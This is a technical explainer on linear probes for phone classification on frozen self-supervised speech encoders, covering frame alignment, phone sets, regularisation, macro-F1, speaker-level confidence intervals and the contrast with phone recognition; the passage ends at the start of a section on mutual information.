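# Linear probes for phoneme classification on frozen self-supervised speech encoders, and what their accuracy shows

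## Speech encoders, frames, phones and the first linear probes

A speech encoder is a neural network that turns a recording of speech into a sequence of vectors, or lists of numbers, one for every 10 or 20 milliseconds of sound. Many encoders learn from audio alone, without transcripts. Researchers call this self-supervised learning because the training targets come from the recording itself. It is useful because transcribed speech is scarce in most languages, while raw recordings are not. In a review of the field, *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning*, Mohamed, Lee and colleagues (2022) describe two ways to use a trained encoder. Engineers can continue training the whole network on a labelled task, or they can keep its weights fixed and feed its vectors to a smaller model.

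An encoder is frozen when its weights are kept fixed. Researchers can study what a frozen encoder has learned by training a very simple classifier to identify the speech sound at each moment, using only the encoder's vector for that moment. A linear probe is a classifier of this kind that consists of one weight matrix, a bias and a softmax (a function that turns scores into probabilities). Its frame accuracy is the share of test moments it labels correctly, and high accuracy usually counts as evidence that the encoder has learned about speech sounds. How good that evidence is depends partly on what audio each vector covers and where the labels come from.

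### From waveform to frames

Speech corpora commonly store sound as 16,000 pressure measurements, or samples, per second. A speech encoder begins with a stack of convolutional layers, which are banks of small filters that slide along the signal and jump a fixed number of positions, the stride, between outputs. The layers' strides multiply to give the number of samples between the stack's output vectors, and each output time step is called a frame. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) used five layers with strides of 5, 4, 2, 2 and 2, so its encoder (CPC for short) produces one vector every 160 samples, or 10 milliseconds. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) used seven layers with a combined stride of 320 samples, or 20 milliseconds. Each of its vectors draws on 400 samples, or 25 milliseconds, so neighbouring vectors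 share 5 milliseconds of audio.

A second network then mixes information across frames. CPC uses a recurrent network, which carries a running summary of the past from one frame to the next. wav2vec 2.0 uses a Transformer, whose attention layers link every frame with every other frame of the recording. After this stage, the vector for a frame can depend on sound far outside its own 25 milliseconds and may hold a good deal of information about the surrounding speech.

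### Phones and phonemes

The English words "pin" and "spin" both contain a p, but speakers pronounce it differently. The p in "pin" is aspirated, meaning it comes with a puff of breath (written [pʰ]), while the p in "spin" is not (written [p]). As UNLV's *Students understanding the complexity of language* explains, sounds like these never occur in the same position in English, so they never contrast. Each of the two sounds is a phone, and /p/, the abstract category that covers both, is a phoneme. Languages group phones into phonemes differently. In Hindi, the same two phones belong to separate phonemes, since [pʰal] means "fruit" and [pal] means "moment".

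Papers on probing use "phone classification" and "phoneme classification" for much the same task. The labels are often finer than phonemes but coarser than phones. For instance, the standard English label sets use one symbol for both the aspirated p in "pin" and the unaspirated p in "spin", so a probe trained on them cannot show whether the encoder's vectors distinguish the two.

### LibriSpeech and TIMIT

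Two English corpora supply most of the labelled frames in the early work. LibriSpeech is a collection of about 1,000 hours of volunteers reading audiobooks for the LibriVox project. OpenSLR's *LibriSpeech ASR corpus* page lists training sets of 100 and 360 hours of "clean" speech and 500 hours of "other", more challenging speech, with separate development and test sets. LibriSpeech comes with text but no phone labels, so researchers get the labels by forced alignment, in which a program looks up the phones of each word in the transcript and estimates when each one occurs in the audio. Many encoders, including the standard versions of wav2vec 2.0, are themselves trained on LibriSpeech audio.

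TIMIT is far smaller and its labels are better. *TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus* (Garofolo, Lamel and colleagues, 1993) contains about five hours of speech from 630 Americans, who each read ten sentences. Transcribers marked where every phone starts and ends, and people checked the result by hand. NIST's documentation, *The DARPA TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus (TIMIT)*, prints one labelled sentence in full, which begins "She had your dark suit". The "sh" runs from sample 7,470 to sample 9,840, or 148 milliseconds, so seven or eight 20-millisecond frames carry its label. The burst of the d in "dark" lasts 410 samples, about 26 milliseconds, and covers one or two frames. Long phones therefore contribute many more frames to an accuracy figure than short ones.

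In the same sentence, the speaker ran "had your" together, so the transcribers wrote a j sound in place of the d. They also marked the t in "water" as a quick tap of the tongue. Their hand labels record phones, whereas a dictionary might have given only the phonemes.

### How the encoders learn without labels

At each frame, CPC applies a linear map *W* (a separate one for each distance ahead) to the recurrent network's summary of the past, *c*, to predict the convolutional vector *z* of a later frame. The network has to pick out the true vector, rather than reproduce it, from a set that also contains vectors from other places. Each candidate's score is exp(*z*ᵀ*Wc*), and the training loss is −log(score of the true vector ÷ sum of all scores). Van den Oord and colleagues reasoned that a network can guess the next instant from the local smoothness of sound alone, but that predicting further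 ahead depends on slower features such as phonemes and intonation.

Wav2vec 2.0 instead learns to fill gaps in a recording. During training, Baevski and colleagues mask about 49% of the convolutional vectors, replacing them with a placeholder in stretches that average 299 milliseconds. The Transformer uses the surrounding speech to produce a vector for each masked frame. The target is a rounded version of the original vector, which the network composes from a limited set of learned entries. The loss is lower when the Transformer's vector is closer to this target than to 100 distractors from other masked frames of the same recording.

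*HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) also masks stretches of speech, but it uses no distractors. It first groups similar frames into numbered clusters, then trains a Transformer to predict the cluster number of each masked frame. The clusters come from standard acoustic features in the first round and from the encoder's own vectors in the next. Pretraining therefore somewhat resembles phone classification with machine-made labels, and the clusters do correlate with speech sounds, although the clustering uses no phone labels.

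*WavLM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) keeps HuBERT's prediction of cluster numbers and adds denoising. Some of the training recordings have noise or a second voice mixed in, but the targets still come from the original speech. WavLM also trains on more audio, 94,000 hours, which includes podcasts, YouTube and sessions of the European Parliament, while HuBERT trained only on audiobooks.

### Where the linear probe came from

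Classifiers on top of learned vectors are older than speech encoders of this kind. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces them to work from 2015 on word embeddings, the vectors that language software uses for words. The linear version with its name comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who studied networks that classify images. For a vector *h* from some layer, the probe computes

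softmax(*Wh* + *b*),

where *W* has one row of weights per class and *b* one number per class. Only *W* and *b* change in training. No correction flows back into the network, and Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points of a system. The mathematics is convenient too. Training such a classifier is a convex problem, which means that it has no false optima in which training could get stuck.

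One of their early results makes it hard to treat a probe score as a measure of learning. A probe on raw images of handwritten digits misclassified 8% of the test set. When the probe was trained on the layers of an untrained network with random weights, the error fell to 2%.

Belinkov and Glass (2017), in *Analyzing Hidden Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, applied the method to speech recognisers. They froze DeepSpeech2, a network that turns audio into letters and was trained on transcripts, so it was not self-supervised. They then ran TIMIT through it and trained a classifier to assign each frame to one of 60 phones. Their main classifier had one hidden layer of 500 units. A linear one scored lower overall but ranked the layers similarly. Always guessing the most common phone gives 7.25% accuracy. The best recurrent layer of the full system reached 33.67%,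 and that of a lighter version reached 37.77%, although the lighter version made more word errors (15% against 12%).

### The CPC experiment of 2018

Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals then applied a linear probe to CPC, an encoder trained without transcripts. They used a 100-hour subset of LibriSpeech with 251 speakers and produced phone labels by forced alignment with the Kaldi toolkit, assigning one of 41 classes to every 10 milliseconds of speech. They trained CPC on windows of 20,480 samples, slightly longer than a second, until it stopped improving after about 300,000 updates. Then they froze it and fitted a linear classifier to the 256-dimensional output of its recurrent network at every frame. This probe has 10,537 parameters, and 100 hours of speech contain about 36 million frames.

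The researchers compared CPC with three alternatives. The first was the same network with random weights, now usually called the untrained baseline. The second was MFCCs (mel-frequency cepstral coefficients), a hand-designed description of sound used long before neural encoders. Computing them involves cutting the signal into short windows, measuring the energy in frequency bands spaced roughly as in human hearing, taking logarithms and compressing the result into a small set of numbers, often 13. The third was a network of the same design with all its weights trained on the labels. The researchers repeated the comparison with speaker identity as the label.

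| Representation | Phone accuracy, 41 classes (%) | Speaker accuracy, 251 classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 27.6 | 1.87 |
| MFCC features | 39.7 | 17.6 |
| CPC, frozen | 64.6 | 97.4 |
| Supervised network | 74.6 | 98.5 |

CPC's phone accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of MFCCs and 10 points lower than that of the fully supervised model. Adding a single hidden layer to the classifier raised accuracy on the same CPC vectors from 64.6% to 72.5%, so much of the remaining gap came from the probe being linear. A single frame's vector was also enough to identify the speaker out of 251 almost every time, which means that the encoder had not discarded speaker information in order to represent the words.

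Van den Oord and colleagues also varied how many frames ahead CPC predicted during pretraining. With 2 frames, the probe's phone accuracy was 28.5%, barely better than with random weights. It rose to 57.6% with 4 frames, 63.6% with 8 and 64.6% with 12, the setting in the table, then fell slightly to 63.8% with 16. This fits their argument about smoothness, because speech hardly changes in 20 milliseconds and a network can predict that far ahead without representing phones.

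Accuracy also depended on where the wrong candidates came from. It was 64.6% with candidates from a mixture of speakers, 65.5% with candidates from the same speaker, and 65.2% with candidates from the current recording alone. Excluding the current recording from the mixed-speaker candidates lowered accuracy to 57.3%, probably because the network could then often identify the true candidate by its voice and had less need to represent what the person was saying. With same-speaker candidates, the same exclusion lowered accuracy only from 65.5% to 64.6%.

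These scores are now out of date, but the set-up remained in use. By the time of *TERA* (2020), a paper on another self-supervised encoder, the common protocol was to use 41 classes and LibriSpeech's 100-hour clean subset. Scores have since risen considerably, and *S-JEPA* (Ioannides, Kieback and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.1% for a linear probe on WavLM. That figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 64.6%, because the 2026 probe uses 67 classes, 20-millisecond frames and a random 80/20 split of LibriSpeech's small "clean" development set, so the same speaker can appear in both parts.

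The 64.6% is hard to interpret even on its own, because a slightly stronger classifier gets 72.5% from the same vectors. Neither figure is simply the amount of phone information in them, which raises the question of what a linear probe measures. A score also needs a baseline, as Belinkov illustrates by asking whether a hypothetical probe score of 87.8 is high or low. CPC's score is 37 points above an untrained network, 25 above MFCCs and 10 below a supervised network, so reporting only one of these gaps can make the encoder look very good or fairly ordinary. The encoder and the probe also used the same 100 hours of audiobooks. The speaker test needs all 251 voices in both its training and its test data, and if the phone test used the same split, its voices were familiar too. The 64.6% may therefore not hold for telephone speech from unfamiliar speakers or for languages other than English.

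## Building a probe: features, frame labels, training and scoring

Probe design can affect accuracy more than the choice between two good encoders. In *TERA*, Liu, Li and Lee report that a linear probe on wav2vec 2.0 labelled 56.4% of LibriSpeech frames correctly. With the same encoder, the probe reached 72.7% when they gave it eight neighbouring frames at a time instead of one. The linear probe of Ioannides and colleagues scored 86.1% on WavLM and 84.8% on HuBERT, a difference of only 1.3 points.

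### Which vectors the probe reads

HuBERT-Base and wav2vec 2.0-Base each have 12 Transformer layers, and every layer produces a vector for each frame. Many researchers use only the last layer, as Ioannides and colleagues did. Liu, Li and Lee also used the last layer, and they had some evidence for the choice. They had first trained classifiers on a weighted sum of all layers, learning the weights along with the classifier, and the last layer got the largest weight in TERA and two other encoders.

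For some encoders the last layer is a poor choice. In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) pretrained HuBERT-Base and wav2vec 2.0-Base from scratch and probed every layer on TIMIT. Their probes had one hidden layer and were scored by macro-F1, which weights every phone equally. For wav2vec 2.0, macro-F1 was 0.83 at layer 8 and 0.69 at layer 12, the last layer. This may partly explain the 56.4% above, because Liu, Li and Lee took features from the last layer of a 24-layer wav2vec 2.0.

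The drop can be much steeper, as Rahul, B. S. and colleagues (2026) found in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*. They probed Gemma-4-12B, a language model that takes in sound without a separate speech encoder, and macro-F1 for phones fell from 0.65 at layer 11 to 0.08 at layer 48. It is safer to train one probe per layer and choose between them on development data (labelled speech kept apart from the training and test data).

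The next choice is how much of the signal around each moment to give the probe. In the original 2018 set-up, the probe gets one frame at a time, so each frame is a separate example and the probe has no information about where a phone begins or ends.

To classify phones rather than individual frames, researchers often use one vector per phone, either the average of its frames or the frame at its centre. *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping* (2026) uses the centre frame because arithmetic on phone vectors works more reliably with it than with averages. For example, adding the difference between [d] and [t] to [p] should give a vector near [b]. Averages are likely less reliable because they include the frames at the edges of a phone, which carry more information about its neighbours. Either way, the probe needs the start and end of each phone even at test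 time, so the task is easier than labelling running speech. Scoring by phone also counts each phone once, however long it lasts.

In *Unsupervised Pretraining Transfers Well Across Languages* (2020), Rivière, Joulin and colleagues used a modified version of CPC. They joined the vectors of eight consecutive 10-millisecond frames end to end, because eight frames last about as long as an average phoneme, and trained the linear classifier on the result. Liu, Li and Lee called this set-up "linear concat" and reported it beside the one-frame probe. Some of their LibriSpeech accuracies follow. APC is an encoder that learns by predicting future frames of a spectrogram, and vq-wav2vec is a predecessor of wav2vec 2.0.

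| Features | One frame (%) | Eight frames (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MFCC | 47.9 | 51.5 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 56.4 | 72.7 |
| vq-wav2vec | 63.4 | 76.5 |
| CPC | 71.3 | 78.5 |
| APC | 72.8 | 79.6 |
| TERA | 74.1 | 78.7 |

TERA scores highest with one frame, and APC scores highest with eight. The encoders with the lowest one-frame scores gain the most from the extra frames, presumably because their single vectors contain less information about the surrounding speech. Every encoder in the table except wav2vec 2.0 has a 10-millisecond hop, so eight frames span 80 milliseconds. For wav2vec 2.0 they span 160, and the longer window may explain part of its 16-point gain. The one-frame score is better for comparison with other work, but an eight-frame score is a useful addition if the window length is given in milliseconds.

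### Placing phone labels on the frame grid

For LibriSpeech and most other corpora, a forced aligner places the phone boundaries, and aligners make timing errors. McAuliffe, Gunter and colleagues (2026) measured these errors in *Montreal Forced Aligner and the state of speech-to-text alignment in 2026*, using TIMIT and Buckeye, a corpus of spontaneous speech that also has hand-corrected boundaries. They develop the Montreal Forced Aligner (MFA) but report where other aligners beat it.

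| Aligner | TIMIT: mean error (ms) | TIMIT: within 25 ms (%) | Buckeye: mean error (ms) | Buckeye: within 25 ms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA 1.0 | 16.4 | 76.2 | 17.6 | 76.2 |
| MFA 3.0 | 12.1 | 83.6 | 13.9 | 83.5 |
| MAUS | 11.3 | 86.8 | 18.4 | 77.9 |
| MAPS | 11.5 | 86.7 | 26.8 | 75.3 |
| BFA | 43.6 | 28.8 | 47.2 | 27.7 |

MAPS was trained on TIMIT, which probably inflates its TIMIT score. The comparison also leaves out boundaries where the aligner and the human transcriber disagreed on the broad type of sound, so it measures timing rather than wrong pronunciations. Timestamps from general speech recognisers are much less accurate. WhisperX misplaced TIMIT word boundaries by 110 milliseconds on average, compared with 20 for MFA 3.0.

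According to *The Mason-Alberta Phonetic Segmenter* (2023), researchers evaluating aligners commonly count a boundary as accurate if it is off by no more than 20 milliseconds. With a hop of 20 milliseconds, that tolerance is a whole frame.

McAuliffe and colleagues count 216,284 phones in TIMIT's 5.38 hours, or about one every 90 milliseconds. If an aligner misplaces each boundary by 12 milliseconds on average, about 12 of every 90 milliseconds, or 13%, carry the neighboring phone's label. By this rough estimate, a probe that agreed perfectly with human transcribers would score only about 87% against the aligner's labels.

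Accuracy can exceed that figure, because a classifier trained on aligned labels can also learn the aligner's systematic errors, such as starting vowels late. When Liu, Li and Lee trained the whole TERA network on aligned LibriSpeech labels, it matched 90.4% of the test labels. The same procedure gave 79.5% on TIMIT's hand-marked labels, though TIMIT also has far less training data.

Every frame needs a single label. Ioannides and colleagues use the phone at the frame's centre. Rahul and colleagues use the phone that covers most of the frame, as does *Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026), a study of speech recognisers that switch languages during training. The two rules always agree when a frame contains one boundary, because the larger part includes the centre. They can differ only when a frame overlaps three or more phones, which requires a very short phone in the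 middle.

An indexing mistake does more damage than either rule. With wav2vec 2.0's 400-sample windows and 320-sample hop, one second of audio (16,000 samples) gives 49 vectors, although 16,000 ÷ 320 is 50. Vector *i*, counting from zero, is centred at sample 320*i* + 200. Shifting every label by one frame mislabels about a fifth of the vectors, because a new phone starts every four or five frames. Before their full run, Rahul and colleagues had their program check that the first recording gave exactly the number of vectors its length predicted, and stop if it did not.

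Even with perfect boundaries, some frames contain two phones. If a boundary occurs every 90 milliseconds, about 22% of 20-millisecond frames and about 45% of 40-millisecond frames contain a boundary. Gemma's frames last 40 milliseconds, so Rahul and colleagues gave each frame a purity score, the share of the frame that its main phone covers, and called it clean if the score was at least 0.80. Of the non-silent frames, 68.5% were clean.

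They then trained one probe on clean frames and another on all frames. Macro-F1 was 0.646 for the first and 0.649 for the second, so including the mixed frames seemed to do no harm. Rahul and colleagues point out that this evidence is weaker than it looks because most of the frames are in both sets, and that a third probe trained only on mixed frames would be a better test. Reporting both scores takes little extra work. With 20-millisecond frames, the share of mixed frames should be roughly half as large.

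### Phone sets and silence

TIMIT's transcribers used 61 labels, some for parts of a single sound. A t, for example, has one label for the closure, when the tongue blocks the air, and another for the burst that follows. Most researchers fold these into 39 classes, a convention that goes back to Lee and Hon in the 1980s. This merges similar sounds, such as the "sh" in "ship" and the "zh" in "measure", and puts all the closures into one class with silence. It also drops the glottal stop, the catch in the middle of "uh-oh", which makes up 1.6% of TIMIT's phones according to *FA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for aligners.

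Some researchers fold classes only when they score. Liu, Li and Lee, for example, used 48 classes on TIMIT and mapped them to 39 before measuring accuracy. For a given classifier, this can only raise accuracy, because it turns some confusions into correct answers and never makes a correct answer wrong.

The number of classes varies between studies, and a finer set gives the probe more ways to make an error. The usual LibriSpeech set has 41 classes. Yang and Tang (2023), in *Towards Matching Phones and Speech Representations*, also use 41, on recordings of people reading the Wall Street Journal. Two of their classes are silence and spoken noise, which leaves 39 speech sounds. TIMIT's 39 classes include silence, so they cover only 38. Chung, Belinkov and Glass (2020), in *Similarity Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, use 42 classes on the same Wall Street Journal corpus, Plantinga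 and colleagues use 51 that cover English, French and German together, and Ioannides and colleagues use 67.

A report should list accuracy on silence separately, since silence is frequent and easy to recognise. For example, if 15% of the test frames are silence and the probe gets 98% of them and 80% of the other frames right, its overall accuracy is 0.15 × 98 + 0.85 × 80 = 82.7%. Without the silent frames, the same probe scores 80.0%. The difference of 2.7 points is twice the gap between WavLM and HuBERT mentioned earlier.

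The labels removed as silence also depend on the phone set. Tanibata and colleagues drop silence after folding and keep 38 classes, which removes the closures of p, t and k as well as the pauses. Rahul and colleagues remove only four of TIMIT's 61 labels, leaving 57 classes. Six of the 61 are closures, so at least two closures must still be in the test.

### Training the classifier

For a frame vector *h*, the probe gives class *k* the probability

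*p*ₖ(*h*) = exp(*w*ₖ·*h* + *b*ₖ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*w*ⱼ·*h* + *b*ⱼ),

where *w*ₖ is the row of weights for class *k*, *b*ₖ is its bias, and the sum runs over all classes. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average over the *N* training frames of minus the log of the probability that the probe gives to the correct class *y*ₙ:

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σₙ log *p*_{yₙ}(*h*ₙ).

The gradient, which gives the direction for changing the weights, is short:

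∂*L*/∂*w*ₖ = (1/*N*) Σₙ (*p*ₖ(*h*ₙ) − 1[*y*ₙ = *k*]) *h*ₙ,

where 1[*y*ₙ = *k*] is 1 if *k* is the correct class for frame *n* and 0 otherwise. The gradient for *b*ₖ is the same without the final *h*ₙ. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so each frame adds a little of its vector to the row of its correct class and subtracts a little from all the other rows.

Suppose three classes have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the first is correct. The probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the loss for this frame is −log 0.665 = 0.41. Before scaling by the learning rate, the update adds 0.335 × *h* to the first row, and subtracts 0.245 × *h* from the second and 0.090 × *h* from the third. As the probability of the correct class approaches 1, the frame's effect on the weights shrinks toward zero.

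With 768-dimensional vectors and 39 classes, the probe has 768 × 39 weights and 39 biases, or 29,991 parameters. Concatenating eight frames as input raises the total to 239,655. TIMIT's usual training set has roughly half a million 20-millisecond frames, so a one-frame probe has far fewer parameters than training frames.

A probe can have more parameters than training frames. Gemma's vectors have 3,840 dimensions, so a probe with 57 classes has 218,937 parameters. Rahul and colleagues capped their sample at 80,000 frames and trained on four fifths of it at a time, so their probe had more than three parameters for every training frame. Such a probe can fit its training frames very closely, and its score on new speakers then depends heavily on how the researcher regularizes it.

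Rahul et al. and Ioannides et al. first standardise the vectors by subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They compute both statistics on the training data alone so that no information about the test data leaks into the probe. Standardising speeds up training and makes the penalty on large weights apply equally to all dimensions. In theory, a linear probe could do without it, because its weights can compensate for any rescaling.

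**Regularisation.** Weight decay, or L2 regularisation, is a penalty that keeps the weights small. Ioannides and colleagues use scikit-learn's logistic regression, which minimises ½‖*W*‖² + *C* × (sum of the losses), with *C* = 1. Dividing by *CN*, where *N* is the number of frames, turns this into the average loss plus ‖*W*‖²/(2*CN*). Rahul and colleagues set the same penalty by hand, as a weight decay of 1/(*CN*). It gets weaker as the number of frames grows, and for 64,000 frames it is about 0.000016. Tanibata and colleagues use a fixed 0.0001. None of these values is right for every encoder, so it is better to try several on development data, separately for each set of vectors.

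**When to stop.** Because the problem is convex, a long enough run with a fixed penalty will approach the best solution. Many probes stop sooner. Plantinga and colleagues train for 300 updates, which they found was enough for accuracy to level off. Rahul and colleagues make 1,000 updates, each on all the training frames at once. Tanibata and colleagues hold out 10% of the training data and stop when the score on it has not improved for three passes. Early stopping also regularises the probe, somewhat like weight decay. However, a fixed, short run favours encoders whose vectors are easy to optimise, so a researcher comparing encoders should check that each probe's accuracy has levelled off.

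**Class weights.** Some phones are many times more common than others. Tanibata and colleagues use balanced class weights, which multiply the loss of each frame by *N*/(*KN*ₖ), where *N* is the total number of frames, *K* the number of classes and *N*ₖ the number of frames in class *k*. With 39 classes, a phone that makes up 1% of the frames gets a weight of 2.6, and one that makes up 10% gets 0.26. The probe then predicts rare phones more often, which usually raises macro-F1 and lowers plain accuracy, so the weights should suit the measure being reported. Rahul and colleagues use no weights, although macro-F1 is their main measure.

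A researcher who tries 12 layers and reports the one with the highest test score has used the test set to choose the layer, so the score will be a little too high. Yang and Tang, like Chung and colleagues, set aside 10% of the Wall Street Journal training set for development and report scores on separate test recordings. Researchers should use that 10% to choose the layer, penalty and stopping point.

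Rahul and colleagues have no separate test set. They select the best of Gemma's 49 sets of vectors using the same five-fold cross-validation that gives the final scores, and they warn against reading much into the single best layer. Layers 8 to 11 all score within 5% of the peak, and the standard error of the peak score is about 0.003. If those four layers were equally good and their errors independent, the highest of their scores would be too high by about one standard error. That is negligible next to a score of 0.65, but it could change which of two closely matched encoders scores higher.

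Each TIMIT speaker reads ten sentences, two of which are the same for everyone. Tanibata and colleagues leave out these two, as is standard, which gives 3,696 training and 1,344 test recordings. Rahul and colleagues use all 4,620 recordings of the training split, so the two shared sentences make up a fifth of their data. Their folds keep speakers apart, but the shared sentences still appear in both the training and held-out data. A contextual network's vectors can reflect the surrounding words, so this overlap may raise the score slightly.

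### Frame accuracy and macro-F1

Some papers report frame error rate, which is 100% minus frame accuracy. Both are easy to understand and depend mostly on how well the probe classifies frequent, long phones.

Macro-F1 corrects for this by averaging the F1 scores of all classes with equal weight. For each class, precision is the share of the frames assigned to it by the probe that belong to it, and recall is the share of the frames belonging to it that the probe assigned to it. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) shows that this equals twice the number of frames correctly assigned to the class, divided by the sum of the number assigned to it and the number that belong to it.

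Either measure can be computed from a confusion matrix, which has one row for each true phone and one column for each predicted phone. The invented matrices below describe two probes tested on the same 1,000 frames, which contain the vowel of "see" (iy), s and the rare zh.

| True phone (frames) | A: iy | A: s | A: zh | B: iy | B: s | B: zh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iy (500) | 490 | 10 | 0 | 470 | 20 | 10 |
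| s (450) | 10 | 440 | 0 | 15 | 400 | 35 |
| zh (50) | 5 | 45 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 40 |

Probe A classifies 93.0% of the 1,000 frames correctly and probe B 91.0%, but A never predicts zh. Probe A's F1 scores are 0.975 for iy, 0.931 for s and 0 for zh, giving a macro-F1 of 0.635. Probe B's are 0.952, 0.911 and 0.593, giving a macro-F1 of 0.819. A researcher who wants to know whether an encoder separates zh from s should therefore prefer B's result, despite its lower frame accuracy.

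A second formula for macro-F1 averages precision and recall separately over the classes, then combines the two averages. For probe B it gives 0.831 instead of 0.819. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) shows that the two formulas can rank classifiers differently and that the second can score a heavily biased classifier far too high. The paper recommends averaging the per-class scores and stating which formula was used. A small test fold may also contain no examples of a rare class, so Rahul and colleagues keep the list of classes fixed across folds to make the averages comparable.

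Scores for each phone or group of phones are often more useful than an average, which can hide differences between them. For HuBERT at the end of pretraining, Tanibata and colleagues found an overall F1 score of 0.76, but the scores by group were 0.82 for nasals such as m and n, 0.81 for fricatives such as s and f, 0.75 for vowels, and 0.71 for plosives such as p and t.

### How uncertain a score is

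Neighbouring frames are far from independent, so a 95% confidence interval that treats all frames as independent will be too narrow. For a probe with 80% accuracy on 50,000 test frames, that interval would be ±0.35 points. Neighbouring frames usually belong to the same phone, their windows overlap, and the Transformer has mixed information between them. They also come from the same voice and microphone. If the probe gets one frame of a vowel wrong, it will often get the next one wrong too.

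Under the standard formula for grouped data, correlated errors increase the variance of the score by a factor of about 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of frames in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between errors within a group. For utterances of 150 frames (three seconds) and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is almost 4, which doubles the interval to ±0.7 points.

Speech recognition research has measured the same effect. In simulations with strongly dependent utterances, *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* (2019) found that ordinary intervals were less than half as wide as valid ones. *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) compared intervals for a recogniser's word error rate on LibriSpeech. Treating utterances as independent gave an interval of 3.54% to 4.00%, and methods that allowed for dependence gave wider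 intervals.

The confidence interval for a probe's score should come from resampling whole speakers, as *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026) does for its own probes. For a phone probe, this means storing the number of correct frames and the total number of frames for each test speaker. A program then draws speakers at random with replacement, as many as there are in the test set, and computes the accuracy over all their frames. It repeats this 1,000 times, and the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results form the interval. For macro-F1, the program stores a confusion matrix for each speaker and adds up the matrices of the speakers it draws. To compare two encoders, it should use the same draw for both and compute the difference in score, because a speaker who is hard for one encoder tends to be hard for the other.

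Resampling utterances is acceptable if there are too few speakers to resample, but it doesn't measure how the score would change with new voices. Test sets can have very few speakers. TIMIT's core test set, on which Liu, Li and Lee report results, has 24.

Other error bars in the literature measure different sources of variation. Chung and colleagues average five training runs and omit the variances because they are negligible, as one would expect from a convex problem. These variances don't measure the effect of the choice of test speakers. Ioannides and colleagues report ±0.1 to ±0.2 points for their linear probes over three random splits of the same recordings. Those splits can even divide the frames of a single sentence, so the small spread shows only that reshuffling the same data changes little.

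Plantinga and colleagues compute intervals over encoders trained from different random starting points, which shows whether a result would hold for another encoder of the same kind. They also removed 5 of their 93 models as outliers because probe accuracy at the middle layer was below 50%. They disclose this rule, but removing runs based on the quantity being studied narrows the interval and may shift the average.

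### Frame classification and phone recognition

Phone recognition uses the same corpora as phoneme probing and often the same encoders, and people easily mistake its scores for probe accuracies. The system has to produce the sequence of phones in an utterance, without times. The score is the phone error rate, which is the edit distance (the smallest number of substitutions, deletions and insertions that turn the system's sequence into the correct one) divided by the length of the correct sequence.

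A probe with higher frame accuracy can also have a higher phone error rate. Suppose the word "pin" lasts ten frames, with two frames of p, five of the vowel ih and three of n. One probe gets every frame right except the middle one of the vowel, which it labels t. Its frame accuracy is 90%. Merging repeated labels gives the sequence p, ih, t, ih, n, which has two phones more than the correct three, so the phone error rate is 2 ÷ 3, or 67%. Another probe starts the vowel one frame late and ends it one frame early. Its frame accuracy is only 80%, but its merged sequence is p, ih, n, so its phone error rate is zero.

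Phone recognisers also usually train with a different loss, connectionist temporal classification (CTC). CTC adds up the probabilities of every way of spreading the correct phone sequence over the frames, with an extra "blank" label for frames that add no phone. It needs only the order of the phones, so a forced aligner's timing errors don't affect it.

Rivière and colleagues used both tasks in one paper. On English, they trained a linear classifier on aligned frames, which reached a frame accuracy of 65.5% with the original CPC and 68.9% with their modified version. They had no aligned labels for ten other languages, so they trained a linear layer with CTC on one hour of speech per language. The average phone error rate was 50.9% with the original CPC and 45.8% with the modified version. The 45.8% can't be converted to a frame accuracy of 54.2%, because a phone error rate counts inserted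 phones and so can exceed 100%, unlike a frame error rate.

The best-known scores for phone recognition on frozen encoders come from *SUPERB* (2021), a benchmark that tests pretrained encoders on ten speech tasks. According to *EH-MAM* (2024), a paper on a later encoder, the phone recognition task uses LibriSpeech's 100-hour clean subset for training, the clean development and test sets for validation and testing, and phone error rate as the main measure. The downstream model is a linear layer trained with CTC loss, so it is as simple as a probe. Depending on the task, the downstream model may read a learned mixture of all the encoder's layers instead of one. A follow-up, *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* (2024), says the aim is to measure how usable the encoders are in real applications, in contrast to earlier work on linear separability.

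The names of the measures are also confusing. Chung and colleagues report a "frame-level phone error rate", which is the frame error rate. Yang and Tang use "phone error rate" both for the error of phone classifiers trained on frozen vectors and for the share of wrongly labelled frames in a cluster analysis. A reader can tell what a phone error rate measures from the loss and the scoring procedure. If there is a CTC loss or an edit distance, it measures recognition, and if every frame has its own label, it is a probe's frame error rate.

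## What the score measures: information a linear readout can reach

Adding a hidden layer to the classifier raised accuracy on CPC's frozen vectors from 64.6% to 72.5%. Mutual information between the vectors and the phoneme labels is a natural candidate for what underlies both scores, because it doesn't depend on the classifier. Nobody can compute it exactly for a speech encoder, but the loss of any trained probe gives a lower bound on it.

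### From a probe's loss to bits

Let *Y* be the phone label of a randomly chosen frame and *X* the encoder's vector for that frame. The entropy of the labels, H(*Y*), is the average of −log₂ *p*(*y*), where *p*(*y*) is the share of frames with label *y*. It measures, in bits, how uncertain the label is before anyone looks at the vector. The conditional entropy H(*Y*|*X*) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards, and mutual information is the difference:

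I(*Y*;*X*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y*|*X*).

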